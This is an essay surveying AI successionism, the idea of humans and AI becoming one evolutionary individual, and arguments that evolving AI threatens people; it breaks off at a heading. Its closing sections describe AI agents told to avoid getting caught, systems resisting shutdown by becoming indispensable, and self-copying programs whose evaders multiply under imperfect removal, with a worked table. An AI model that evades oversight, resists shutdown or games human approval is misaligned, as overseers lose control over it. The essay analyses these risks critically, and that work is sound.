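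Two philosophical works explain how machines could come to matter more than people. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether some being might one day deserve priority over humans, as a human does over a frog. A being might do so by having much more of something that already counts morally, such as happiness. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, considers digital minds that get far more benefit than humans from the same resources. If a digital mind ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it could live through a thousand years of pleasant experience in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom note that such minds could make the world better from an impartial point of view while leaving humans worse off, because the minds might have a stronger claim to land, energy or public money.

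The charge of favouritism is not enough to justify machines succeeding humanity. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton, at a 2023 discussion in Toronto, called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. Sutton said that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that people should sometimes regard them more as citizens than as tools. (He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars.) But a country can grant newcomers citizenship without handing itself over to them. Fair treatment would give machines a share of the future, but to justify giving them all of it, a supporter must also claim that whoever can produce the most value should control the most resources.

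### Inevitability and duty

Sutton mostly argues that succession will happen, not that it should. He gave Patel four reasons: no single authority or shared outlook governs humanity, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced people. Either result would satisfy him, so his argument is compatible with both the merger view and the successor view.

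The first and last of these reasons are the weakest. Governments that disagree about much else have still banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be much harder to ban because it is worth so much more, but the lack of a common outlook doesn't make agreement impossible. Power also doesn't always go to the most intelligent. The physicists who built the atomic bomb were probably cleverer than the politicians who took charge of it. A much larger gap in intelligence might change that, but Sutton would have to show why.

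David Shapiro, a writer who used to hold the successor view, accepts that machines will surpass people at almost everything but doubts that they will therefore replace humanity. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026), he argues that nobody will make money by investing in a replacement for humanity, and that people might use superintelligence to perfect the human body instead of leaving it behind. He recognises that people could also give way to machines by accident, through many small decisions to delegate. A lack of investors in a replacement wouldn't prevent that, because each decision could be profitable by itself.

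Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, goes further and treats succession as something that physics favours. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement online in 2022, writes as Beff Jezos, and his co-author writes as bayeslord. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, the tendency of some matter to rearrange itself to absorb and use up more energy from its surroundings. They infer that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. They say life does this by reproducing, intelligence does it better by finding new sources of energy, and markets do it on the scale of a civilisation. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up this process. The movement "has no particular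 allegiance to the biological substrate", so its members don't mind whether the intelligence that spreads is human.

The physics supports less than this. Jezos and bayeslord appeal to the Crooks relation, which compares a process with the same process running backwards. If a process produces an amount of entropy ΔS, it is e^(ΔS/k) times as likely as its reverse, where k is a constant of nature. For ΔS = 10k, the ratio is about 22,000. This explains why broken eggs don't reassemble themselves, but it doesn't rank futures by how much energy they use. Burning a forest also turns free energy into entropy much faster than letting it grow. Jezos and bayeslord could answer that fires go out, while intelligent beings look for more fuel. That may be true, but it is an argument about what intelligence can do and doesn't follow from thermodynamics. Even if there were a real tendency toward futures that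 use more energy, that wouldn't show that people ought to help it along.

Jezos and bayeslord also borrow from biology. They cite the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Suppose half of a population leaves one offspring each and half leaves three, for an average of two. In the next generation, three-quarters belong to the more fertile type, and the average rises to 2.5. If everyone had left two offspring, the average would have stayed at two. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that regulation slows progress by making firms and technologies more alike. But fitness in Fisher's theorem means the number of offspring, not usefulness, and harmful technologies can also spread quickly.

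Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher and the best-known organiser of the successor view, treats succession as a duty that people could fail to carry out. Vox reports that he described consciousness as a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity as the torch that carries it for now. In his view, if a better torch became available, people should pass the flame on. Calling this a duty makes sense only if succession is not inevitable and the flame could go out.

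### What would make a successor worthy

Faggella hopes for a machine he calls a "worthy successor". Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025) summarises the idea as an AI so far ahead of people in both morals and intellect that it ought to decide what becomes of earthly life. Besides greater intelligence, Faggella says it would need consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, the capacity to keep creating new abilities and new kinds of value.

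Each trait excludes a different kind of machine. A system that filled the galaxy with factories but felt nothing would fail the test of consciousness. A system that kept itself in permanent bliss and never changed would be conscious but would fail the test of autopoiesis. Faggella cares about autopoiesis because he thinks most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered. Tangermann reports in *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity* that Faggella invokes the philosophers Spinoza and Nietzsche in support. Faggella borrows Spinoza's word *potentia* for the powers by which a living thing keeps itself going, and he wants a successor that will keep adding to them.

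Neither trait requires the successor to be kind to people. A machine could be conscious and endlessly creative and still treat humans as people treat ants. Faggella deliberately bases his test on value in the universe as a whole, so a successor could pass it even if every human were worse off.

Rees makes his own welcome depend on consciousness alone. In an article for Scientific American, he and a co-author wrote that a future of unconscious machines would seem bleak, but that if the machines are conscious "we should surely welcome the prospect of their future hegemony". Faggella, in *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, used a stronger phrase as the title of an interview with Rees. To welcome the distant prospect of machine rule is not the same as to step aside for it. Elsewhere Rees has treated consciousness as less of an open question. Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has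 No Long-Term Future*, wrote that once robots can observe and interpret the world as well as people do, we will have no more reason to think them zombies than to think it of each other. (A zombie, in philosophy, is a being that behaves like a conscious person but has no experiences.)

Jezos and bayeslord see no need to worry about zombies. They expect consciousness to appear in any intelligence above a certain size and complexity, and they claim that unconscious intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. That claim depends on a conscious machine being able to do something that an otherwise equally capable unconscious one couldn't, and they don't explain what that would be. Some people don't require the successors to be conscious. Samuel met a researcher from a major AI company who would accept the end of humanity because AI systems had learned from human writing, so the human spirit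 would in some sense live on, though a library would preserve it in the same sense.

Moravec's argument about competition raises a harder problem for Faggella, because if competition shapes every mind in the long run, a successor that started out worthy would lose any trait that didn't help it compete. Careful design would affect only the first generations. Rees is more hopeful. He thinks natural selection favoured aggression as well as intelligence, but that machines that design their own successors need not be aggressive or even want to expand. Faggella's project requires Rees to be right, because a designer's choices about a successor's character can last only if selection no longer shapes that character.

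### Consent and timing

Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary. This is difficult to reconcile with his belief that succession is inevitable, because people who refused a brain implant would still have to live in a world where machines hold most of the power.

Patel accepted all four of Sutton's reasons but didn't find the conclusion reassuring. Sutton had said that people can choose to see AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were family. He suggested a more modest aim, based on good parents, who don't plan their children's careers but do try to teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on universal values, and warned people against feeling entitled to control the future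 because they were here first.

Others care less about consent. A biologist at the same gathering as the AI researcher wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution, and he accepted that only a select group of people would make it through. At the Toronto discussion, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas said there are virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. New Zealand's moa, a giant flightless bird, is a counterexample. People didn't need to hate it to hunt it to extinction within a few centuries of arriving there.

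The research organisation Forethought has proposed an arrangement that would avoid much of this conflict. AI systems that pursue the good would get distant parts of space to fill with as much value as possible, and present human values would continue to govern the region around Earth. The machines would give up very little by leaving people the Sun, which is one of more than a hundred billion stars in this galaxy alone. Anyone who wants to maximise value therefore has almost no reason to want humanity gone, provided that the machines keep the bargain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a still milder idea of succession. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, Faggella interviewed him about a future in which the successor is a whole civilisation that has grown wiser with the help of AI.

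Supporters also disagree about how soon succession will or should come. Jezos and bayeslord want it as quickly as possible. According to NUS News, Sutton expects superintelligent agents to take several decades to arrive and to be an "unalloyed good". In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), he opposed fear-driven centralised control of AI and recommended courage, pride and a sense of adventure. Rees thinks machines may overtake people within one or two centuries. Faggella, quoted by Tangermann, described his San Francisco symposium as advocacy for "the slowing down of AI progress, if anything", to make sure that it is going in the right direction. Slowing down follows from his criteria, because a race to build the first superintelligence would leave little time to find out whether it was conscious.

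### How far the view has spread

That symposium took place in June 2025 in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. About 100 people came, including AI researchers, company founders and philosophers. Faggella said he organised it because the big AI laboratories know that AGI is likely to end humanity but have incentives not to discuss it.

A second, invitation-only meeting followed in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel attended on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. She found people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Not everyone present held the successor view. Some wanted to enhance humans, and the former congressman Brad Carson told the audience that AI should remain a tool. Faggella called Carson brave for coming and said most people in the room disagreed with him.

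Samuel concludes that the view is becoming highly influential, citing support for effective accelerationism among wealthy investors. Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's company. But an investor can like the movement for its hostility to regulation without wanting machines to replace people. Shapiro, who knows the view from the inside, says its supporters are growing in number but still few. The meetings and investments don't show how many people in the industry hold the view.

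The philosopher Émile Torres thinks counting AI successionists misses most of the problem. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject the label but still want posthumans to take over, because they want to be the posthumans themselves. Torres's examples include OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has written that digital copies of human minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits, though with risks.

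Torres separates people who want posthumans to live alongside ordinary humans (the coexistence view) from those who want posthumans to replace them (the replacement view). But Torres expects coexistence to lead to replacement, because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and still use up resources, so they would soon die out. By this reasoning, Kurzweil's promise that enhanced minds would look after people who refuse enhancement is not believable, and the merger view leads to human extinction almost as surely as the successor view.

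Torres is right that a reader who worries only about AI successionists will overlook people whose plans could have the same result. But calling all of these people pro-extinctionist goes too far, because someone who hopes for coexistence can misjudge the consequences of a plan without wanting them. The argument about resources is also weak for a civilisation that has spread across the galaxy, which could feed a few billion people with a tiny fraction of its resources. It is much stronger for the first decades, when posthumans and ordinary people would compete for the same land and electricity on one planet.

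## The view that people and AI could become one new individual

Torres expects posthumans and ordinary people to compete until one side disappears. In the history of life, however, competitors have occasionally become parts of a single organism. The composite view uses these cases as a model for how people and AI could become one individual, and Rainey has developed this view in the most detail. Rainey asks whether a person and an AI could reproduce and undergo selection as a single unit, whereas Kurzweil asked whether an enhanced person would still be the same person.

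Rainey argued in 2023 that people and AI could soon become one new individual without anyone intending it. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) is more cautious. It says his latest paper sets out how biologists could recognise such a change but doesn't predict that it will happen.

### How two microbes became one cell

Animals, plants and fungi are made of complex cells, which have a nucleus and nearly always contain mitochondria, the small structures that supply most of the cell's energy. Complex cells began roughly two billion years ago, when two free-living microbes, a bacterium and an archaeon, joined. Archaea look much like bacteria but belong to a separate branch of life. The American biologist Lynn Margulis made the modern case for this merger in the 1960s, when most of her colleagues rejected it.

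The partnership probably started with one microbe depending on the other's waste for food. Such arrangements are common and usually loose, because either partner can leave and reproduce elsewhere.

Once the bacterium lived inside the archaeon, the two began to reproduce together. When the host divided, its bacteria passed into the daughter cells. A bacterium that multiplied fast enough to kill its host now died with it, so selection favoured bacteria that multiplied more slowly.

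Because the host and its bacteria reproduced together, the host's descendants carried descendants of the same bacteria, and a combination that worked well could spread as a unit. In most animals, including humans, only the mother passes on mitochondria. Rainey explains that mitochondria from two parents would compete inside the offspring, and that harmful mutations could then spread among the mitochondria.

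In the last step, the bacterium lost its autonomy. Most of its genes disappeared or moved to the nucleus. A free-living bacterium typically has several thousand genes, but human mitochondria have only 37 and get more than a thousand of their proteins from genes in the nucleus. They still divide inside the cell but can't survive outside it.

Biologists call this kind of change a transition in individuality, in which things that once reproduced separately become parts of something that reproduces as a whole. It is hard to explain how one begins, because selection among groups can't make them start reproducing if it only works on groups that already reproduce. Rainey proposes that outside circumstances can make groups reproduce at first, as scaffolding holds up an unfinished building.

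His laboratory demonstrated this with two strains of one bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The researchers filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures, which looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells, discarded the others, and used two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen well to start 60 new ones. This gave the mixtures parents and offspring. When the researchers chose wells at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over after 35 rounds. When they chose the yellowest wells, both strains survived.

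The bacteria in this experiment still relied on the researchers to keep the two strains together. Rainey expects that further rounds would favour mutants that keep the strains in balance by themselves, and mathematical models support this, but the experiment didn't get that far.

### Relatives and strangers

Biologists call a transition fraternal if it joins relatives and egalitarian if it joins unrelated organisms. The cells of an animal's body are relatives because they all come from one fertilised egg, so a skin cell's genes reach the next generation through eggs or sperm even though the skin cell itself does not. Relatives have little reason to compete, and the main difficulty is getting the group to reproduce as a group. In an egalitarian transition, such as the one that joined the archaeon and the bacterium, each partner could already reproduce, so the difficulty was getting them to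 do it together. The partners in an egalitarian transition can still become very unequal, as happened with the mitochondrion.

Rainey thinks people will almost certainly never join with one another as bees do. Human societies, like Godfrey-Smith's empires, don't reproduce in any clear sense. He imagines a state that assigns people to groups, forbids them to have children outside their group, and splits each group in two when it reaches some target. Selection would then act on the groups, but only while somebody enforced the rules, because members could gain by breaking them. A stable version would need one woman to bear all the children while everyone else worked for her, which he calls "truly horrific".

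A person and an AI are not biologically related, so the complex cell, which formed when a bacterium and an archaeon merged, is the better model for them. One important difference is that the bacterium had its own ancestors and its own way of reproducing before the merger, whereas people made AI.

### Tools and transmissible cancers

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) compares AI with other things that living lineages have produced from within. Most stay part of the lineage. Hammers, languages and beaver dams, for example, affect which of their makers survive but do not reproduce without them.

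An ordinary tumour dies with its host, but transmissible cancers, which occur in dogs, Tasmanian devils and several kinds of shellfish, can infect other animals. The dog cancer began in a single dog thousands of years ago and spreads when dogs mate. Its cells descend from that dog's cells, but they now vary, multiply and undergo selection as a separate population that lives at the expense of dogs.

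A product of the lineage can also become part of how the lineage reproduces. Some bacteria make a glue that holds them together in floating mats. Mutants that stop making the glue benefit from the mat without contributing to it. But they can also swim away and start new mats, and in laboratory experiments such mutants have come to function roughly as the mat's eggs.

By these standards, AI is still a tool. If AI systems began to copy themselves and spread whether or not they helped people, they would resemble the dog cancer. If they became part of how human families or organisations reproduce, the result would be what Rainey calls an autogenic transition, one that starts from within a lineage. He warns that people could easily overlook such a transition because its new part would have started as an ordinary tool.

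A hammer and its owner could in theory also become one new individual, because the hammer affects its owner's life and parents can hand it down. Rainey singles out AI because it learns from its user and responds at once, so the two can adapt to each other much faster than a carpenter and a hammer.

### Three routes to a shared lineage

Rainey's 2026 paper describes three ways in which AI might become part of a new individual.

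Today's large language models persist and change over time without reproducing, because companies retrain them and keep the improvements. Rainey and the France-based biologist Michael Hochberg had already imagined a worldwide system of this kind in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). It would learn from people and shape them in return. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists what Rainey and Hochberg consider early signs, including AI's influence on people's choice of partners, their careers and their access to education.

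Such a system could affect who has children, but it would not produce a true individual, because combinations of people and AI would not produce new combinations. Selection also needs differences to act on. If every family relied on the same AI, the AI could not be the reason some families left more descendants than others. Any differences in how well people got along with it would be differences between the people. In the 2026 paper, a system like this is scaffolding that might help a new individual to form.

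**AI lineages that pair with people.** Here AI systems would copy themselves with variations, evolve separately and form partnerships with people, much as the two microbes did. The partners could become a true individual if they reproduced together, for instance if copies of the AI passed to its user's children. But an AI that could spread faster by moving to new users would gain little if its current user had children. Microbes that pass only from parent to offspring tend to become harmless or helpful, since they die out if their hosts leave no descendants. Those that jump between hosts can do much more damage and still spread.

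Rainey accepts that conflicts would arise and that the partnership would need ways to punish or exclude cheats. In a separate viewpoint article, Rainey (2023) called natural selection a highly effective way to train AI, but a risky one because the AI's goals might differ from those of its trainers.

**AI that children inherit.** Rainey considers a person with an inherited AI the clearest candidate for a true individual. Each child would receive an AI copied from its parents' AIs, including what those had learned from the parents. A dependable rule for passing the AI on would be enough, so it would not have to be in anyone's genes. A law could provide that rule, and some parents already hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions still on them.

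The pair would then meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. If some families' AI was good at detecting illness early, while other families' AI encouraged its users to put off having children, the first kind of AI would become more common over the generations, along with any human traits that worked well with it.

### Would the pair really reproduce?

Nothing ties the copying of AI to human reproduction today. Rainey answers that a law could impose the tie, and that people would then become so dependent on their AI that the law would no longer be needed. But people can depend on AI in general without depending on the one their parents used, just as someone who needs a phone to find their way can use anybody's phone. Early complex cells, by contrast, could get the bacteria they needed only from a parent.

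Rainey also dismisses the idea that human groups could become new individuals, because somebody would have to enforce the rules permanently. A law on inherited AI has the same weakness, since parents who wanted the best for their child would often prefer a newer model.

Selection on families would also be slow. Suppose one family in a hundred has a kind of AI that leads to 10% more children than other kinds, and every child receives the mother's kind. Half of all families would have it after about 48 generations, or some 1,300 years. Even if this kind of AI doubled the number of children, reaching half would take almost two centuries. AI companies replace their main models at least once a year, so whatever the children inherited would have to survive hundreds of replacements. Personal records and settings might survive, but most of what an AI can do comes from the underlying model, which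 millions of unrelated families share.

Supporters could reply that culture changes much faster than genes. In *Humans Are In The Middle Of "A Great Evolutionary Transition"*, Spalding (2025) reports that Tim Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine argue that human groups are slowly turning into superorganisms held together by culture. She quotes Wood as saying that "cultural evolution eats genetic evolution for breakfast." One of their examples is eyeglasses, which correct bad eyesight without any genetic change.

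But the third route works less well the faster AI spreads. Culture moves fast because people can copy anyone. If a useful AI spreads to every household within a year, children's AI is no more like their parents' than like a stranger's, so the family and its AI are not inherited together.

Researchers who regard human cultures as new individuals face a similar problem, because social groups don't clearly reproduce. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* explains that Dinah Davison and Richard Michod dealt with this by proposing that sets of linked traditions evolve, such as the skills needed to hunt large game. Applied to AI, this would mean that habits of using AI evolve together, which is plausible but doesn't make their users parts of a new organism.

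Rainey's most promising answer to the problem of time involves businesses. Firms vary and compete, but they don't normally produce offspring. If a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new place and recruit new people to work with it. The new firm would resemble its parent, and market competition would favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably. Firms could go through several generations in a decade. Restaurant chains already do something similar with training manuals, though a manual, unlike an AI system, can't make decisions or learn.

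The people in such a firm, however, would join as adults, leave when they found better work, and raise children who might never work there. They would not be inherited, so they would be more like the bacteria a baby picks up from its surroundings after birth than like mitochondria. The lineage would consist of AI systems and routines, and it would select people for how well they complied.

If people and AI did become one evolutionary individual, they would not have to share a single mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) sorts human–AI relations into five levels, from using a tool for one task to sharing a system of thought. The middle levels include relying on AI to organise information and working with it so regularly that the person's next step depends on the AI's, and the AI's on the person's. At the highest level, a person and an AI would keep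 joint memories that both could use and correct. The person's recollections would change the AI's records, and those records would change what the person later remembered and inferred. Shi thinks AI already commonly supports people's thinking, but that nobody has shown a case of the highest level. Kurzweil's merged minds would have to reach that level, but Rainey's composites would not, because their parts only have to reproduce together.

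### A society of people and agents

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, whose team at Google studies the foundations of intelligence, is more interested in combining minds than in shared reproduction. The Harvard Gazette's *artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports that his theory of intelligence draws on Margulis's work. With the sociologist James Evans and the design theorist Benjamin Bratton, he argues that intelligence has always grown by joining minds into larger groups, and that its next jump will happen the same way.

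Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make this case in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They begin with primates, whose intelligence increased with the size of their social groups. Language then let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's lifetime. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and they say the system was functionally more intelligent than the scribe.

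They expect billions of people to work with an even larger number of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. One person might direct many agents, or one agent might serve many people. An agent with a difficult problem could make copies of itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. They therefore reject Good's picture of one machine that keeps improving itself, and expect intelligence to grow more like a city.

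As evidence, they cite their own research on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their working before they answer. This working often reads like a debate between voices that question and correct each other. When the researchers strengthened this conversational style, the models gave more accurate answers. This is good evidence that debate helps reasoning, but in each case all the voices came from one model trained by one company, so we can learn little from it about how separate people and agents with different interests would work together.

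Evans and colleagues also think that training each AI to please its user will not work for a society of billions of agents. They propose institutions modelled on courts and markets, in which roles matter more than who fills them and some AI systems check others. For instance, a labour department's AI might look for discrimination in a company's hiring system.

They insist that people will keep a place in these institutions, but their history doesn't guarantee it. Scribes kept their place because nothing else could do the accounts. But a person can hold back a stronger AI, as happened in the experiments on human–AI pairs. A society of minds could therefore become more intelligent by leaving people out of many of its decisions, unless people had the power to insist on staying.

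In an essay for the Long Now Foundation, Agüera y Arcas (2025) argues that people and machines already form one living system. He defines life by function, so a cochlear implant is as much a part of it as a kidney is. Like a kidney, an implant can't reproduce by itself, but the number of implants grows every year because a larger system makes them. He also points out that today's city populations couldn't survive without tractors, trucks and pumps. He sees AI as the next stage in a long history of symbiosis.

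This reasonably describes how much people and machines depend on each other, but that dependence does not make them an evolutionary individual in Rainey's sense. There is only one worldwide system of people and machines, with no parents, offspring or rivals, so natural selection can't act on it as a whole.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Agüera y Arcas also points to an experiment in which self-copying programs arose from random code. Earlier researchers had usually written the first self-copying program themselves. In the 1990s, for example, Thomas Ray put one into a virtual computer called Tierra, where its descendants evolved into parasites and cooperating groups. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had also found self-copying programs by random search.

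In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random characters. Only ten of the 256 possible characters were instructions, and two of those copied a character from one place to another. In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and separated the halves. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, but nothing rewarded them for copying. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds.

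The computer also changed a few characters at random, but self-copiers took over about as often when the researchers turned these mutations off. Only three of 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 rounds, so a lucky set of starting programs was rarely the cause. The researchers concluded that self-copying came mainly from programs modifying themselves and each other.

According to a summary of his lecture in Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), Agüera y Arcas went further, saying that such artificial life evolves through small self-copiers merging into larger ones, not through the random mutation and selection that biologists usually assume.

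A later study by his own team undermines part of that claim. The original experiment had detected self-copiers only after they took over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that could recognise the first self-copier to appear. The original system produced one after an average of about five million programs. Drawing programs at random took 29 million, but only 450,000 when half of the characters were instructions. A well-chosen mix also beat the original system when the researchers changed one character in 200 at each step.

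Knierim and colleagues also limited how far pieces of code could combine into longer ones. Self-copiers still appeared, but they no longer took over. Merging therefore helps self-copiers spread but isn't necessary for the first one to arise. They add that their system is not an effective model of how organisms recombine genes.

The two studies together show that self-copying can begin in random code without anyone aiming for it. But the researchers supplied a great deal, including instructions for copying and a computer that ran every program without requiring anything from the programs. No self-copiers arose when they tried SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, in which the shortest known self-copier was 60 characters long. The experiments are weak evidence about people and AI, because all the programs were of the same kind and none existed independently of the system that ran them.

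### What people would lose

In every known transition in individuality, the parts lost much of their independence. Genes on a chromosome no longer copy themselves separately, and most cells in a body leave no descendants after it dies. Rainey warns in a 2026 paper that people could end up like mitochondria. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. Once selection acts on the whole, it favours whatever arrangement makes the whole succeed, regardless of which partner created the other. Rainey and Hochberg imagine a future in which people might provide reproduction and energy while AI handles the information.

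Hochberg replied to this concern in the institute's announcement of their paper, saying the change would not necessarily be threatening because many past transitions reduced autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of life. This benefits the whole organism but may not benefit its parts. Mitochondria, for example, have been extremely successful at leaving copies of themselves, but people want more from life than reproduction.

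The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer the process towards cooperation while keeping human agency. These aims are compatible only if the process stops before people and AI fully become one individual. People could work closely with AI and keep the right to change it, switch it off or raise children without it. Those freedoms would break the link between a family and its AI, so selection could not act on the two as a pair.

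Compulsory inheritance would remove these freedoms. Rainey worried in 2023 that a government or religious group could control it and alter what passed from parents' devices to their children's, so that the AI steered each new generation towards the group's aims.

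## The view that evolving AI is a threat

Rainey compares runaway AI with the dog cancer, and those who see evolving AI as a threat expect something similar unless people prevent it. Their warning comes from biology, where whatever spreads best becomes common, even if it harms everything around it.

### Competition and selfish traits

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) bases this warning on the premises that natural selection may become the main force shaping AI and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would soon become rare, because lions with the gene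 would leave fewer cubs of their own.

Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Armies, companies and private users want AI for different purposes, so there will be many different systems. Developers make new systems by altering old ones or reusing their data and designs, so the new ones resemble the old. People also copy some systems far more than others. He counts imitation as heredity, even where nothing reproduces, because the mathematics of selection requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones. This is a much looser standard than Rainey's, and most products on sale would meet it.

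In his account, selfish traits spread through competition. Suppose one firm tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other firms will copy it. Or suppose one system is easy to switch off, while another is part of so many daily operations that switching it off would be very expensive. The second system will last longer, although nobody asked for a system that resists shutdown. AI can also spread by seeming useful when it isn't. People who reward it for answers they believe are right also reward wrong answers that match their own mistaken beliefs.

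Hendrycks expects oversight to weaken for similar reasons. Managers check an AI's work carefully at first, then less as months pass without an error, because checking costs money. He thinks a few responsible developers couldn't stop this, because less scrupulous ones would outcompete them. He also doubts that the forces behind cooperation among animals would protect people. Animals help relatives, who share their genes, and partners who are likely to return the favour. AI systems aren't related to people, and if they surpassed people at everything, they would have little use for human favours.

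Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety. As evidence, he compares today's AI with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Engineers could read Deep Blue's rules, but nobody wrote the rules that a language model follows, and developers have discovered some of their models' abilities only after release. The comparison shows that developers gave up transparency for better performance, but not that AI has acquired traits that help it spread against people's wishes.

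In another of his examples, though, competition favoured the safer product because users noticed the difference. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had the advantages of a monopoly, but once it became known as slow, unstable and insecure, people abandoned it for browsers such as Google's Chrome.

Hendrycks also answers the successor view, arguing that unrestrained evolution would be bad for the successors too. Animals have evolved claws and shells, or toxins and antibodies, in arms races that use up resources and often leave neither side better off than its ancestors. People who left AI unrestrained out of respect for it could condemn it to permanent conflict.

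### Evolvable AI

Eörs Szathmáry, who helped give the theory of major transitions its standard form, co-wrote *Evolvable AI* with Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, and Luc Steels, who founded an AI laboratory in Brussels. The paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, calls AI evolvable if its components, its learning rules and the conditions of its use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In practice, this means AI systems that copy themselves with variations that their copies inherit.

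Evolution could act on something smaller than a whole model, such as an agent's code, the written instructions that steer a model, or an adapter, which is a small file that changes how a large model behaves. Training a leading model takes a huge amount of computing power, but an ordinary computer can copy and edit a set of instructions instantly.

Müller and colleagues distinguish two ways in which such systems could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and which systems get copied. Programmers have done this since the 1960s with genetic algorithms, which vary a set of candidate solutions, keep the best and vary those again. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody chooses, and whatever copies itself best in its surroundings becomes common.

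Thomas Ray's Tierra is a small, safely enclosed ecosystem of computer programs. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that parasites appeared in it, followed by hyper-parasites and programs with a kind of immunity, none of which Ray had programmed. Müller and colleagues conclude that selfish copying reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

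They worry that current research is moving AI from breeding towards an ecosystem. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. Better coding agents can then write better versions of themselves. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a reply to the PNAS paper, the philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that people chose the programming problems, so they still decide which agents have descendants. Boudry is right that this is breeding, although the agents now do part of the breeder's work.

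### Control that leaks

The most important argument in the PNAS paper is that an imperfect attempt to contain an evolving organism "is bound to undermine its own efficiency", because it gives the greatest advantage to whatever can get around it. Antibiotics promote resistance in this way, and Müller and colleagues expect imperfect control of AI to promote escape.

Suppose a million copies of a self-copying program are running on computers where nobody wants them. One in 10,000 has a trait that hides it from the people trying to remove it, and passes that trait to its own copies. Each round of removal deletes 90% of the others. Ignoring any copying between rounds, this is what happens:

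| Rounds of removal | Evaders left | Others left | Evaders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 100 | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 6 | 100 | 1 | 99% |

The effort seems to work well for four rounds, as the total falls from a million to 200, but then it stops working. If the survivors instead multiplied back to a million between rounds, all at the same rate, the percentages would be the same, and after five rounds more than 900,000 of the copies would be evaders.

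Stricter control makes the evaders' share grow faster if they can still escape it. If each round deleted 99% of the others, evaders would make up half the population after two rounds instead of four. Even if each round also caught half of the evaders, they would be in the majority after six rounds at the original deletion rate.

The example assumes that evaders exist from the start and that the defenders never change their methods. With only 1,000 copies, there is about a 90% chance that none is an evader, so a quick response to a small outbreak would probably succeed. The arithmetic also applies only to AI systems that copy themselves, and not to a model that a company withdraws and deletes, which leaves no hidden copies to multiply.

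### Why AI could evolve faster than organisms

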